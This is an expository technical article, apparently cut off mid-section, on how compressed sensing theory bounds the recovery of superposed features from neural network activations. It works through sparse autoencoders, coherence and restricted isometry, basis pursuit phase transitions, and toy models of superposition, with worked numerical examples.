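# Compressed sensing limits on recovering superposed features from neural activations

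## Features, sparse codes and the classical limit on recovering them

Compressed sensing is a branch of applied mathematics for recovering a long vector from a small number of linear measurements when most of the vector's entries are zero. Its central theorems date from the mid-2000s and were motivated by medical scanning and digital imaging. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks have since borrowed it, because a layer may represent far more properties of its input than it has activations, with only a few of those properties applying to any one input. Recovering the properties from the activations then closely resembles reconstructing a scan from fewer measurements than it has pixels.

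Sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for recovering features from neural activations, never reconstruct a layer's activity perfectly, and their error is larger on some models than on others. One possible explanation is that some models pack their features more densely. Evaluating that explanation requires a rough idea of the density at which recovery fails, which the classical theory specifies unusually precisely for one family of decoders.

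### The linear feature model

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of d numbers, the activation vector y. A feature is a property of the input that the layer represents, such as the text being in French. In the linear feature model, feature i has a fixed direction aᵢ in the d-dimensional activation space, and on each input it has a value xᵢ, which is zero unless the feature is active. The activation is the sum of the directions, each scaled by its value:

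y = x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + xₘaₘ = Ax

Here m is the number of features, A is the d × m matrix whose columns are the feature directions, and x is the code, the vector of all m feature values. Each direction has length one, so a feature's scale is contained in its value. On a given input, k entries of x are nonzero. Each feature is active with probability p, so k averages pm.

The model is an idealisation with some evidence behind it. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave a vision network pictures of an elephant, of a pink ball, and of the two together. The activations for the elephant and the ball added up to something close to the activation for the joint picture. The same was true for photographs of a dog and a cat, and across ten further examples the addition worked on activations but failed on raw pixels. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*,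 a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), collects cases that don't fit the model, where a quantity runs along a curved surface in activation space or one concept fills several dimensions. Nobody yet knows how common such cases are.

If m is no larger than d, the directions can all be at right angles, and the inner product of y with aᵢ returns xᵢ exactly. If m exceeds d, some of them have to overlap. A layer that represents more features than it has dimensions is in superposition, and the price is interference. Reading feature i by taking the inner product with its own direction gives

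⟨aᵢ, y⟩ = xᵢ + Σⱼ ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ xⱼ, with the sum running over all j other than i,

and everything in the sum is interference. An inactive feature contributes nothing to it, which is why rare firing makes superposition affordable at all. Note that the definition concerns directions, and individual neurons do not come into it. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles, rotated by 45 degrees, make every neuron respond to both while losing nothing, so a neuron that responds to several unrelated things is weak evidence of superposition.

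A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations to try to recover x. Its encoder turns y into a long, mostly zero code z, typically by one linear map followed by a fixed nonlinearity, as in z = ReLU(Wy + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the largest entries. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions weighted by z. The researcher chooses the length of z, and the average number of nonzero entries in z is called L0. The length of z and L0 don't have to match the model's own m and k.

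### Rebuilding, recovering, learning

People who say that an SAE "works" may mean that it reconstructs the activation y well, recovers the true code x, or has learned the true directions in A. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

Reconstructing y is trivial if the code can be dense. For example, the dictionary (the set of directions used for reconstruction) could consist of the d coordinate axes and their negatives, and the code could list the positive and negative parts of every entry of y. A ReLU encoder can compute this code, and the reconstruction is perfect for every possible activation, but we learn nothing about the model from it. The code has around d nonzero entries, while the true code might have a fortieth as many. All the difficulty comes from requiring few nonzero entries, so a reconstruction score means little without the code's L0 (its number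 of nonzero entries). The usual score is unexplained variance, the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations.

Compressed sensing proper is the problem of recovering x when A is known, and the classical theorems apply only to this case. This assumption is natural in engineering, since the engineer built the measuring device and knows its matrix.

In a neural network, A is unknown and has to be learned from activations, a further problem called dictionary learning. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains that this needs extra assumptions because, for any invertible m-by-m matrix M, the directions AM with the codes M⁻¹x produce the same activations as A with x. Identifying the true directions requires sparse codes and sufficiently varied data. An SAE is trained to find the directions and the codes at the same time, so if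 it reconstructs activations poorly at a given L0, the cause may be a true code with more active entries than the SAE allows, an encoder that picks the wrong entries, or a dictionary with the wrong directions. Packing more features into the layer could plausibly make any of these problems worse.

### What "dense" means

Superposition density can mean features per dimension, m/d, or active features per dimension, k/d. The two can differ by orders of magnitude. The running example in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' paper has a million features, with 100 active at once. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, a typical width for a language model, m/d would be about 244 and k/d about 0.024.

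Researchers have not settled on a single measure. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities called capacity, including m/d, the largest overlap between two directions, and the fraction of a dimension dedicated to each feature. They add their own, the packing degree, which counts the features per dimension that a given kind of decoder can recover to a given accuracy. The packing degree is awkward for comparing models because its value for the same layer changes with the decoder. The ratios m/d and k/d describe only the layer and its inputs, and the sharpest theorems of compressed sensing depend on them.

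### Too many codes, and when only one is sparse

The equation y = Ax is a system of d equations in m unknowns. When m exceeds d, the vectors h with Ah = 0 form a space of at least m − d dimensions. Adding any of them to the true code leaves the activation unchanged. In the running example, that space has nearly 996,000 dimensions, so the activation alone leaves x almost entirely undetermined.

An activation can still determine its code uniquely if the code is sparse enough. Suppose two different k-sparse codes, meaning codes with at most k nonzero entries, gave the same activation. Their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and A would map it to zero, so some set of at most 2k feature directions would be linearly dependent. The size of the smallest linearly dependent set of columns is called the spark of A. *Compressed Sensing for Wireless Communications* (2015) gives the standard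 condition that every activation has at most one k-sparse code if and only if the spark exceeds 2k.

Three directions in a plane are as well separated as possible when they are 120 degrees apart, but the features they represent still can't always be recovered. A single active feature can be, because any two of the directions are independent. With two active features, recovery can fail. The directions a₁, a₂ and a₃ sum to zero, so a₁ + a₂ equals −a₃, and the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same activation. Ruling out negative values removes that collision, but Shi and colleagues note that all three features firing equally still produce the same activation as none firing, so no decoder can tell those inputs apart.

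In high dimensions such accidents are rare. If the directions are random, any d of them are almost surely linearly independent, and Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, observe that 2k + 1 dimensions then suffice to determine every k-sparse code. For one fixed code, k + 1 dimensions are enough, according to *Deterministic Bounds for Restricted Isometry of Compressed Sensing Matrices* (2011). By the 2k + 1 standard, a layer of 4,096 dimensions could hold about 2,000 active features at once, out of any number of candidates. Recovering them generally means trying every set of k columns to see which one can produce y, and for 100 active features out of a million there are about 10⁴⁴² sets. Finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that works for every matrix, but the classical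 theory gives conditions on A under which a fast method does work.

### Overlap between directions

The easiest of these conditions to check uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between any two feature directions. Coherence has a floor, the Welch bound, which follows from counting. Collect all inner products between directions in an m-by-m table. Its diagonal entries are all 1 and sum to m, and the table has rank at most d, which together force the squares of all its entries to sum to at least m²/d. Take away the diagonal and the squared overlaps between different directions come to at least m(m − d)/d. The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the root-mean-square one, so

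μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))),

which for m much larger than d is close to 1/√d. For 4,096 dimensions the floor is 1/64, or about 0.016.

Dividing the same total by m shows that one direction's squared overlaps with all the others add up, on average, to at least m/d − 1, so the number of features per dimension sets a minimum on the potential interference. The actual interference on a given input depends on how many features are active. A typical squared overlap is about 1/d, so if k features are active with values of unit size and random sign, the interference on another feature's readout has a typical size of √(k/d). In the running example that is 0.16, against a signal of 1. If the contributions from all hundred active features instead had the same sign, with each overlap at the Welch floor, the interference would be 1.6, which is larger than the signal.

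Coherence guarantees have to allow for that unlucky case. The spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, so k-sparse codes are unique when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. *Restricted isometric compression of sparse datasets into low-dimensional varieties* (2024) states the companion result that basis pursuit, a fast method explained below, recovers every k-sparse code under the same condition, written as μ < 1/(2k − 1). When μ is at the Welch floor, the guarantee stops near k = √d/2, so in 4,096 dimensions it covers at most 32 active features. A million random directions in that space would have a largest overlap nearer 0.11, which reduces the limit to about five.

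That limit applies to what coherence can guarantee, and in practice recovery continues to work well beyond it.

### Restricted isometry

Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, replaced the pairwise condition with one on whole groups of directions. The restricted isometry constant δₛ is the smallest number δ for which

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

holds for every code x with at most s nonzero entries. A small δₛ means that any s of the directions behave almost like a set at right angles: combining them neither cancels out nor blows up. Nothing of the kind needs to hold for all m directions together, and when m exceeds d it cannot.

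If δ₂ₖ is below 1, no nonzero code with at most 2k nonzero entries can map to zero, so no two k-sparse codes map to the same vector. (For the three directions in a plane, δ₃ equals 1 because their sum is zero.) A somewhat stronger condition guarantees that a fast algorithm can recover the code. In the version that *Compressed Sensing with Coherent and Redundant Dictionaries* (2010) quotes, basis pursuit succeeds whenever δ₂ₖ is below √2 − 1, about 0.41. Low coherence implies small isometry constants, as *Nullspace Property for Optimality of Minimum Frame Angle Under Invertible Linear Operators* (2016) notes, but a matrix can also have small isometry constants at values of k far larger than its coherence can guarantee.

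The guarantee has two weaknesses when applied to a neural network. Checking it directly requires knowing the columns and examining every group of 2k of them, which is infeasible at realistic sizes. The guarantee is also very pessimistic. For random matrices with d equal to m/2, Candes and Tao could certify recovery only when at most 0.023 percent of the entries of x were nonzero. In their own experiments with matrices of that shape, recovery worked up to about 17 percent, about seven hundred times the certified limit.

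### Basis pursuit and its relatives

Basis pursuit replaces the count of nonzero entries with the sum of their absolute values, ‖x‖₁, and picks the code with the smallest sum among all codes satisfying Ax = y. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. It tends to find sparse codes because the codes whose sum is at most some number fill a diamond-shaped body with its corners on the coordinate axes. As that number increases, the diamond grows from the origin until it first touches the flat set of codes satisfying Ax = y, and the solution is where they touch. In high dimensions, they usually first touch at a corner or a low-dimensional face, where the points have few nonzero entries.

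When the equation need not hold exactly, a closely related problem trades misfit against sparsity: minimise ½‖y − Ax‖² + λ‖x‖₁, with λ setting the price of activity. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) solves it by repeating one simple update from x = 0:

x ← shrink(x + ηAᵀ(y − Ax)),

where η is a step size and shrink pulls every entry towards zero by ηλ, setting the smallest ones to exactly zero. FISTA is the same procedure with momentum from earlier steps, which makes it converge much faster. Orthogonal matching pursuit takes a greedier route. It finds the direction that best matches the activation, refits all the directions chosen so far by least squares, subtracts the result, and looks for the best match to what remains.

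All of these methods perform per-input inference, meaning they solve a new problem for each activation. Starting from zero, the first ISTA update is shrink(ηAᵀy), a linear map followed by a fixed nonlinearity, which is the form of a standard SAE encoder. Each later update uses y − Ax, the part of the activation that the current code does not yet account for, to remove interference that a single pass leaves in. An SAE makes only one pass, and it learns its linear map from data, so the map need not be Aᵀ.

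### How wide the layer has to be

The best-known result in compressed sensing combines restricted isometry with random matrices. If the directions are random, then with very high probability basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code once d reaches a constant times k log(m/k). The required width d thus grows in proportion to the number of active features, k, and only logarithmically with the number of candidates, m. *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (Candes and Tao, 2004) showed that in general no other set of measurements of the same size could give fundamentally better accuracy. A plain linear readout that has to succeed on every combination of active features needs a much larger width, which grows almost as the square of k.

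Barin-Pacela and colleagues put numbers to this. A million features with 100 active need about 920 dimensions under the formula, and about 20,000 for a linear readout. A width of 4,096 falls comfortably between. The 920 leaves out the constant, however, as does the similar chart in which Klindt and colleagues mark the recoverable region for several real model widths. Donoho and Tanner worked the constant out. When m is much larger than d, basis pursuit recovers a typical code, with active features in random places and with random signs, once

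d > 2k log(m/d),

using natural logarithms. Solved for the running example, this gives about 1,330 dimensions. Recovering every code without exception takes about 2ek log(m/(d√π)), where e is 2.718…, and that comes to roughly 2,900. Both still fit into 4,096, though with less to spare than the headline figure suggests.

Turning the question round gives the largest number of active features that a layer of 4,096 dimensions can support with a million candidates. The answer depends heavily on the standard of success:

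| Standard of success | Largest k |
|---|---|
| One k-sparse code fits each activation, random directions, unlimited search | about 2,050 |
| Basis pursuit finds a typical code, random directions | about 370 |
| Basis pursuit finds every code, random directions | about 150 |
| Coherence alone guarantees basis pursuit, best possible directions | 32 |

The entries are calculated from the formulas above. The 150 is somewhat optimistic because its formula overestimates the limit at finite sizes. "The compressed sensing limit" for a language model could mean any of these entries, which span a factor of more than sixty.

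Unlike the other figures, the one for typical codes marks a sharp threshold. In *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, Donoho and Tanner (2009) plot k/d against d/m. As the problem grows with both ratios held fixed, the probability that basis pursuit recovers a random sparse code goes to 1 below a certain curve and to 0 above it. At d = m/2, the curve is at k/d = 0.385. If the values in the code can only be positive or zero, as in an SAE's code after a ReLU, and the decoder uses that fact, the limit rises to 0.558. This advantage shrinks as m/d grows, and both curves approach 1/(2 log(m/d)) when m/d is very large.

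That last expression matters for dense models because the limit on active features falls slowly as the total number of features grows. At 100 features per dimension, it allows about 0.109 active features per dimension. At 1,000, it allows 0.072, a reduction of about a third for ten times as many features. So if two models differ only in m, even by a factor of two or three, an ideal sparse decoder should handle them almost equally well, while doubling k uses up the margin nearly twice as fast. A difference in k/d is therefore the likelier reason that one model is harder than another for such a decoder.

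In *Living on the edge*, Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013) explain why recovery changes abruptly from success to failure. The directions from the true code that lower ‖x‖₁ form a cone. Basis pursuit fails when moving in one of these directions leaves the activation unchanged, that is, when the cone shares a direction with the null space of A, the set of vectors that A sends to zero. For a random matrix, the null space has m − d dimensions and a random orientation. Amelunxen and colleagues assign the cone an effective dimension and prove that the cone and the null space almost never share a direction if their dimensions add up to less than m, and almost always do if the sum is more. The transition between these two cases is only of order √m wide. Basis pursuit thus needs d to exceed the cone's effective dimension, which is larger for denser codes.

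These proofs assume random directions, but training does not choose a network's feature directions at random. Experiments by Donoho and Tanner give some evidence that the results hold more widely. They ran 2,948,000 optimisations with eight other kinds of matrix, including random rows of a Fourier matrix and sparse matrices of zeros and ones. For every kind, the point of 50 percent success closely followed the theoretical curve. Statistical tests found small departures from the random case, but these shrank as the problems grew. However, the kinds they tested share what Donoho and Tanner describe as an air of orthogonality, and a matrix of all ones is a trivial counterexample. The theorems do not establish whether the results extend to feature directions that cluster by meaning, with months in one group and programming languages in another.

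### What noise changes

Real activations will not be exact sparse sums, so we write them as y = Ax + e, where e is whatever the sparse code leaves out. In *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005) handle this case by relaxing basis pursuit so that the recovered code only has to match y to within the size of e. Under a slightly stronger isometry condition, the error in the recovered code is at most a constant times the size of e, and for reasonable matrices the constant is around 9 or 10. They argue that no method could do fundamentally better, because even someone who knew in advance which features were active, and only had to fit their values, would have an error about as large as e.

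The bound extends to codes that are only roughly sparse, with a few large values and a long tail of small ones. The extra error is proportional to the summed magnitudes of all but the k largest entries, divided by √k. This case is probably more realistic for a language model, where many features may be weakly active at once. Such a code has no exact sparsity k to compare with a limit, and the error grows smoothly with the total magnitude of the tail.

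Noise can also make the recovered code considerably less accurate than the reconstructed activation, even when every condition of the theorem holds. The procedure keeps the reconstruction within the noise level of y, but the error in the code may be several times that level.

### From firing probability to busy inputs

The theorems are stated in terms of k, the number of features active on one input. A statistical description of a network instead gives p, the probability that a feature is active, and k varies from input to input. If the m features fire independently, k follows a binomial distribution with mean pm and standard deviation √(pm(1 − p)), which is close to √(pm) when p is small. If a million features each fire on one in ten thousand inputs, k has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and it exceeds 132 on about one input in a thousand. The spread is larger relative to the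 mean when the mean is smaller. With a mean of 10, k is 18 or more on about one input in seventy.

If a layer's width were exactly at the transition for the average input, recovery would therefore fail on about half of its inputs. Recovering the features for all but one in a thousand inputs requires the width for k = 132, which is about 1,690 dimensions by the formula for typical codes, compared with 1,330 for the average input.

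Independence is the most favourable assumption, but features in text are correlated. A paragraph of French contract law, for example, will activate many features about French and many about law together. Even correlations too weak to notice in any one pair can greatly increase the spread of k, the number of active features, because a million features form half a trillion pairs. If the average correlation between two features were one in ten thousand, the standard deviation of k in the running example would rise from 10 to about 100, as large as the mean. Inputs with 300 active features would then not be unusual, and some would reach the roughly 370 that the 4,096-dimensional layer can support, even though the average input stays far below that limit. A TopK encoder, which gives every input the same number of active entries, would have too few for inputs with many active features and more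 than it needs for inputs with few.

For any single value of k, exact recovery by basis pursuit either nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. But when averaged over inputs with a wide range of k, the success rate declines gradually as p rises, so a smooth measured curve is not evidence against a sharp limit at each k.

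## A small trained network: how rarely features fire and how many share a dimension

The classical theorems describe what a decoder can recover when the feature directions are given. In a neural network, training determines those directions and can leave some features out. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to inspect completely.

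### The toy model

The input to the toy model is the code x itself. Each of its m entries is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. The network squeezes x into d dimensions and tries to rebuild it:

y = Ax,  x̂ = ReLU(Aᵀy + b).

The columns of A are still the feature directions, but training now sets their lengths too. If a column's length is near zero, the network does not represent that feature. Training minimises the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ stands in for how useful feature i would be to a real network's task.

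The second half of this network, a linear map followed by a ReLU, has the same form as an SAE's one-step encoder. The setting is mostly kinder to it than a language model would be. Here training adjusts the directions and the readout together, so the features end up arranged in a way that suits a one-step readout, whereas an SAE has to work with directions that a language model acquired for other purposes. (In one respect the toy model is stricter, since it must read features out with Aᵀ and an SAE may use any matrix.)

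Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features, 5 dimensions and importances falling as 0.7ⁱ. On dense inputs (p = 1), the network gives each of the five most important features its own dimension and drops the other fifteen. A network without the ReLU does the same at every p. With the ReLU, the network represents more features as p falls. The less important ones start sharing dimensions as antipodal pairs, two features pointing in opposite directions, and when features are rare enough even the most important ones overlap with others. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed essentially the same pattern at a larger scale. With five features in two dimensions, the network stores two antipodal pairs and drops the fifth feature at p = 0.2, and arranges all five as a pentagon at p = 0.1.

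The ReLU makes this difference because of what happens when a single feature is active. If feature j has value 1 and everything else is zero, an inactive feature i contributes

Iᵢ · ReLU(⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ + bᵢ)²

to the loss. A negative overlap costs nothing, and a slightly negative bias cancels small positive overlaps as well, at the price of shrinking the true signals a little. A linear network pays for the square of every overlap and never gains by storing more than d features.

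This reasoning assumes that each input has only one active feature. The assumption is reasonable for a pentagon at p = 0.05, where two or more features are active on about 2 percent of inputs. It fails for the layer in the running example, where about 100 features are active at once and their combined interference can exceed the signal. The neat shapes in the toy model are therefore poor evidence of the geometry of a real layer, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were partly peculiar to that model.

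### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, where two independent features share one dimension as an antipodal pair, so y = x₁ − x₂. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The ReLU decoder returns ReLU(y) for the first feature and ReLU(−y) for the second. The best linear decoder with a constant term returns p + y/2 and p − y/2.

| x₁, x₂ | Probability | y | ReLU readout | Best linear readout |
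|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | p, p |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | p + ½, p − ½ |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | p − ½, p + ½ |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | p, p |

The ReLU decoder makes a mistake only in the last row, where the two features cancel and it reports both as absent. Its squared error on each feature is therefore p². Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the unexplained variance is

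p² / (p(1 − p)) = p/(1 − p),

which is 0.11 at p = 0.1, about 0.01 at p = 0.01, and goes to zero as the features become rarer.

For the linear decoder, the covariance of x₁ with y is p(1 − p) and the variance of y is 2p(1 − p). The squared correlation is ½ whatever p is, so half of each feature's variance stays unexplained. For any linear code y = αx₁ + βx₂, the explained fractions are α²/(α² + β²) and β²/(α² + β²). These sum to 1, so explaining more of one feature means explaining less of the other.

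The ReLU decoder has a lower error than the linear decoder only when p is below 1/3. At p = 1/3, both leave half the variance unexplained. The same threshold determines whether sharing the dimension reduces the total error. The antipodal pair has a total error of 2p², which is lower than the p(1 − p) from storing only x₁ and guessing the mean for x₂ when p is below 1/3.

Shi and colleagues show a more general linear limit. For m uncorrelated features of equal variance in d dimensions, any linear readout leaves at least 1 − d/m of the total variance unexplained. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 99.6 percent. This is consistent with the earlier estimate for the same layer, in which interference had a typical size of 0.16 against a signal of 1, because each feature is active on only one input in ten thousand and the squared error includes the interference on the other 9,999.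 A nonlinearity can remove most of that interference. If the interference is roughly Gaussian, a readout that returns 1 when the same inner product is above 0.7 and 0 when it is below would leave about 6 percent of the variance of a 0-or-1 feature unexplained. A poor linear reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing from a layer.

### Sharp changes in what gets stored

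Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's, I, from 0.1 to 10, and p from 1 to 0.01. For each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The networks stored only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions.

The boundaries between these outcomes can be approximated by hand. With values uniform between 0 and 1, an antipodal pair fails only when both features are active, and the error on each is then the smaller of the two values. Its mean square is 1/6, so the loss is (1 + I)p²/6. Ignoring the second feature and outputting its mean costs I(p/3 − p²/4). When I is at most 1, the antipodal pair is better if

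p < 4I / (2 + 5I),

which is 0.57 for equally important features and 0.16 if the second is a tenth as important. An unimportant feature has to be rarer before it is worth storing, because its interference damages the important one. At the boundary the two losses cross, and the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other.

Researchers outside Anthropic replicated these experiments, and the paper includes their comments. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases and found another arrangement, where both features point the same way when they are frequent and important. He also found that the best weights shift smoothly in other parts of the diagram. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions, so the position of a boundary such as 0.57 applies only to this network.

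### Fractions of a dimension

To see how many features share a dimension when all are equally important, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions. Stored features have directions of length near 1 and dropped ones near 0, so the sum of squared lengths is approximately the number of features stored. Dividing d by that sum gives the dimensions per feature. As p fell, this number stayed near 1 and then near ½ over wide ranges instead of declining smoothly. At the ½ plateau, the features formed antipodal pairs.

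The same idea works for a single feature. For directions of length one, define

Cᵢ = 1 / Σⱼ ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩²,

where the sum includes j = i. A feature at right angles to all others has C = 1. In an antipodal pair, the sum is 1 + 1 and C is ½. In a pentagon, a feature overlaps two neighbours by 0.309 and the two opposite corners by −0.809, so the sum is 2.5 and C is 2/5. The trained features clustered at such fractions: ¾ for tetrahedra, ⅔ for triangles, ½, 2/5, and 3/8 for a twisted cube called a square antiprism.

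Elhage and colleagues call this quantity feature dimensionality. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) calls it feature capacity, and Shi and colleagues show that the two definitions agree. The capacities of all features in a layer sum to at most d, so their average is at most d/m, the inverse of features per dimension. Capacity describes the features' geometry, not how well each feature can be recovered. For example, an antipodal feature has capacity ½ at any p, but its unexplained variance under the ReLU decoder falls from 43 percent at p = 0.3 to 0.1 percent at p = 0.001.

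*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* describes training as allocating a limited capacity among features wherever it reduces the loss most. In the paper's model, which has a quadratic activation, moderately important features get a fraction of a dimension only if their kurtosis (the fourth moment divided by the squared variance) is above 3, the value for a Gaussian. Otherwise each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing. A feature that takes the values +1 and −1 with total probability p has kurtosis 1/p, so the threshold is again p = 1/3. Features that fire once in ten thousand inputs are far below this threshold.

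In the toy model, doubling d doubled the number of features stored, and m made no difference as long as it was much larger than d. The number of stored features per dimension therefore depended only on p. The compressed-sensing limit on m/d also depends only on p. Substituting k = pm into the required width, which is of order k log(m/k), makes the largest possible m/d roughly proportional to 1/(p log(1/p)). With Donoho and Tanner's constant for typical codes, a layer of any width could hold up to about 750 features per dimension if each feature fires on one input in ten thousand.

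Elhage and colleagues also studied features that fire at different rates. They started from a pentagon at p = 0.05 and made one of the five features progressively rarer. The other four moved towards it, and when it fired about 2.5 times less often than the others, the best arrangement became two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature dropped. A layer can hold more features when all of them are rarer, but a feature that is rare compared with its equally important neighbours gets left out.

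### What carries over from compressed sensing

Elhage and colleagues list four ways their model differs from compressed sensing: its decoder is a single network layer, its sparsity is a probability, it learns its own matrix A, and its features differ in importance. These differences weaken different parts of the classical theory.

Guarantees that basis pursuit will succeed don't apply to a one-layer decoder, which is much weaker than an optimisation procedure. Proofs that a width is too small for any decoder to recover the features still hold. The soft sparsity also undermines guarantees for every k-sparse code, because k, the number of active features, varies between inputs and any guarantee has to allow some probability of failure.

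The learned matrix is a bigger problem, since it need not be random or have restricted isometry. An antipodal pair violates the isometry condition because a₁ + a₂ = 0, which makes δ₂ at least 1. Dropping a feature violates it too. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues prove that a toy network needs width of order k log(m/k) if it recovers all inputs to within a small error and its matrix has restricted isometry at sparsity k. An antipodal network, the arrangement that training most often produced, meets neither condition once k is 2 or more, so the theorem does not constrain it.

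When features differ in importance, a toy network can reach a low loss by recovering a few important features well and ignoring the rest. Compressed sensing requires recovering the whole vector, so the network's loss can't be compared directly with a recovery threshold. Elhage and colleagues find it suspicious that both subjects have phase changes, but the resemblance may be superficial. The classical threshold becomes sharp only as the problem grows very large, while the toy model's jumps already appear with two features and one dimension, simply because two loss curves cross.

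### How far superposition can lower the loss

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds for a close variant of the toy model. The variant keeps the shared matrix and the independent, equally important features, but its feature values are symmetric around zero, it has no bias, and it replaces the ReLU with an odd power t^q, such as the cube. The bounds also assume that m exceeds d^q.

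A network that always outputs zero has a loss proportional to pm, the average number of active features. Let G be the largest reduction from that level that any choice of A can achieve. Leaving out constants that depend on q and on the distribution of the values, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner show that G is

- at least min(p·d^q, d·p^(1/q)), and
- at most min(p·d^q, d).

The cap at d also requires that active values follow a bell-shaped distribution with tails comparable to a Gaussian's. A linear network, or one with its features at right angles, achieves only about pd.

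The term d^q comes from interference between features. If d^q directions have overlaps of about 1/√d and one feature is active with value 1, each of the others receives interference of about 1/√d, which the power function shrinks to about d^(−q/2). The squared error is then about d^(−q) per feature, which adds up to about 1 over d^q features, comparable to the signal. With more features, the interference would outweigh what they contribute. In the very sparse case, a cubic activation thus raises the number of usefully stored features from around d to around d³.

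The bounds match when p is at most d^(−q). At that rate, at most one of the d^q stored features is active per input on average, so the exact result holds only where features are hardly ever active together. For a cubic activation and 4,096 dimensions, p must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. At p = 10⁻⁴, ignoring constants and assuming enough features, the lower bound is about 190 and the upper bound 4,096, compared with 0.4 for a linear network. Superposition clearly helps there, by a factor of between several hundred and ten thousand. Numerical optimisation with 10 and 15 dimensions, 6,000 features and a cubic activation agreed with the theory for small p but did not settle what happens for larger p. The lower bound also relies on directions built with finite-field algebra, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that gradient descent finds such structured directions.

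Dividing the upper bound by the starting loss, pm, puts it in terms of density. The explained fraction is at most a constant times the smaller of d^q/m and d/k. The first term limits the number of features, and the second limits how many are active. The d/k limit applies more widely because its proof doesn't depend on the activation function and allows features to fire together in any pattern. It is also loose, since d/k is about 41 in the running example and a fraction can't exceed 1 anyway. The limit would exclude something only if k were comparable to d.

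### Features that fire together

In all of these results, interference adds error, but it doesn't have to when features are correlated. Suppose two features always have the same value and share one dimension, each with a weight of 1/√2. The readout of the first is ½x₁ + ½x₂. The second term is interference by definition, but because x₂ equals x₁, the readout equals x₁ and the error is zero.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, generalise this. If the feature values vary within a subspace of at most d dimensions, a linear network can project onto that subspace and reproduce every feature exactly, however large m is. The direction of feature i then has squared length less than 1, and interference from correlated features makes up the rest of its value. The bound of 1 − d/m on linear readouts doesn't apply, because it assumes uncorrelated features.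 The projection also needs smaller weights, since the squared lengths of its directions sum to d, compared with roughly m when each feature keeps a full-length direction and a ReLU filters out the interference. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the projection.

Prieto and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 12 features whose correlations form a ring. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the learned directions formed a circle that followed the correlations. With 6 to 10 dimensions, the networks switched to antipodal pairs, and with 12, each feature had its own dimension. They then used real text. The features were 10,000 common words, and each input recorded which of them appeared in a passage of Wikipedia. At 200 dimensions, words with related meanings clustered together. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight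 decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle and "Christmas" lay near "December", so the presence of one word helped to reconstruct the other.

Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, found that features that fire together tended to be at right angles. These features were side by side only when space was short, and merged into a single direction when they were also frequent. Differences in the data probably explain the disagreement. The correlated features in Elhage and colleagues' experiments were active at the same time but took independent values, so each pair varied in two dimensions and merging it lost information. Words in text are much more redundant. However, a passage in this dataset spans 20 lines or paragraphs, and words that co-occur at that scale may not be active together at a single position in a language model.

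Constructive interference helps only while the correlations hold. If "Christmas" appears in a passage about July, its readout will be too low because it relied on "December" also being active. A sparse decoder may also choose the wrong direction, since nearly parallel directions are hard to tell apart. Yet the activation y becomes easier to reconstruct, because most of its variance lies in fewer dimensions. Two layers with the same m/d and k/d could therefore give an SAE quite different reconstruction errors, and features could be harder to identify in the layer with the lower error.

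## A linear readout that must work for every combination of features

Training a toy network minimises its average error, so the network can still make large errors on rare combinations of features. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how wide a layer must be for a linear readout to work for every combination.

### Two claims about linear features

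Garg, Kleinberg and Peng separate the common idea that models store features linearly into two claims. The first, linear representation, is that activations follow the model y = Ax, in which each active feature i adds its direction, scaled by its value xᵢ. The second, linear accessibility, is that a linear probe can recover those values. Feature i is linearly accessible if there is a fixed probe vector bᵢ such that ⟨bᵢ, y⟩ is within ε of xᵢ for every input under consideration.

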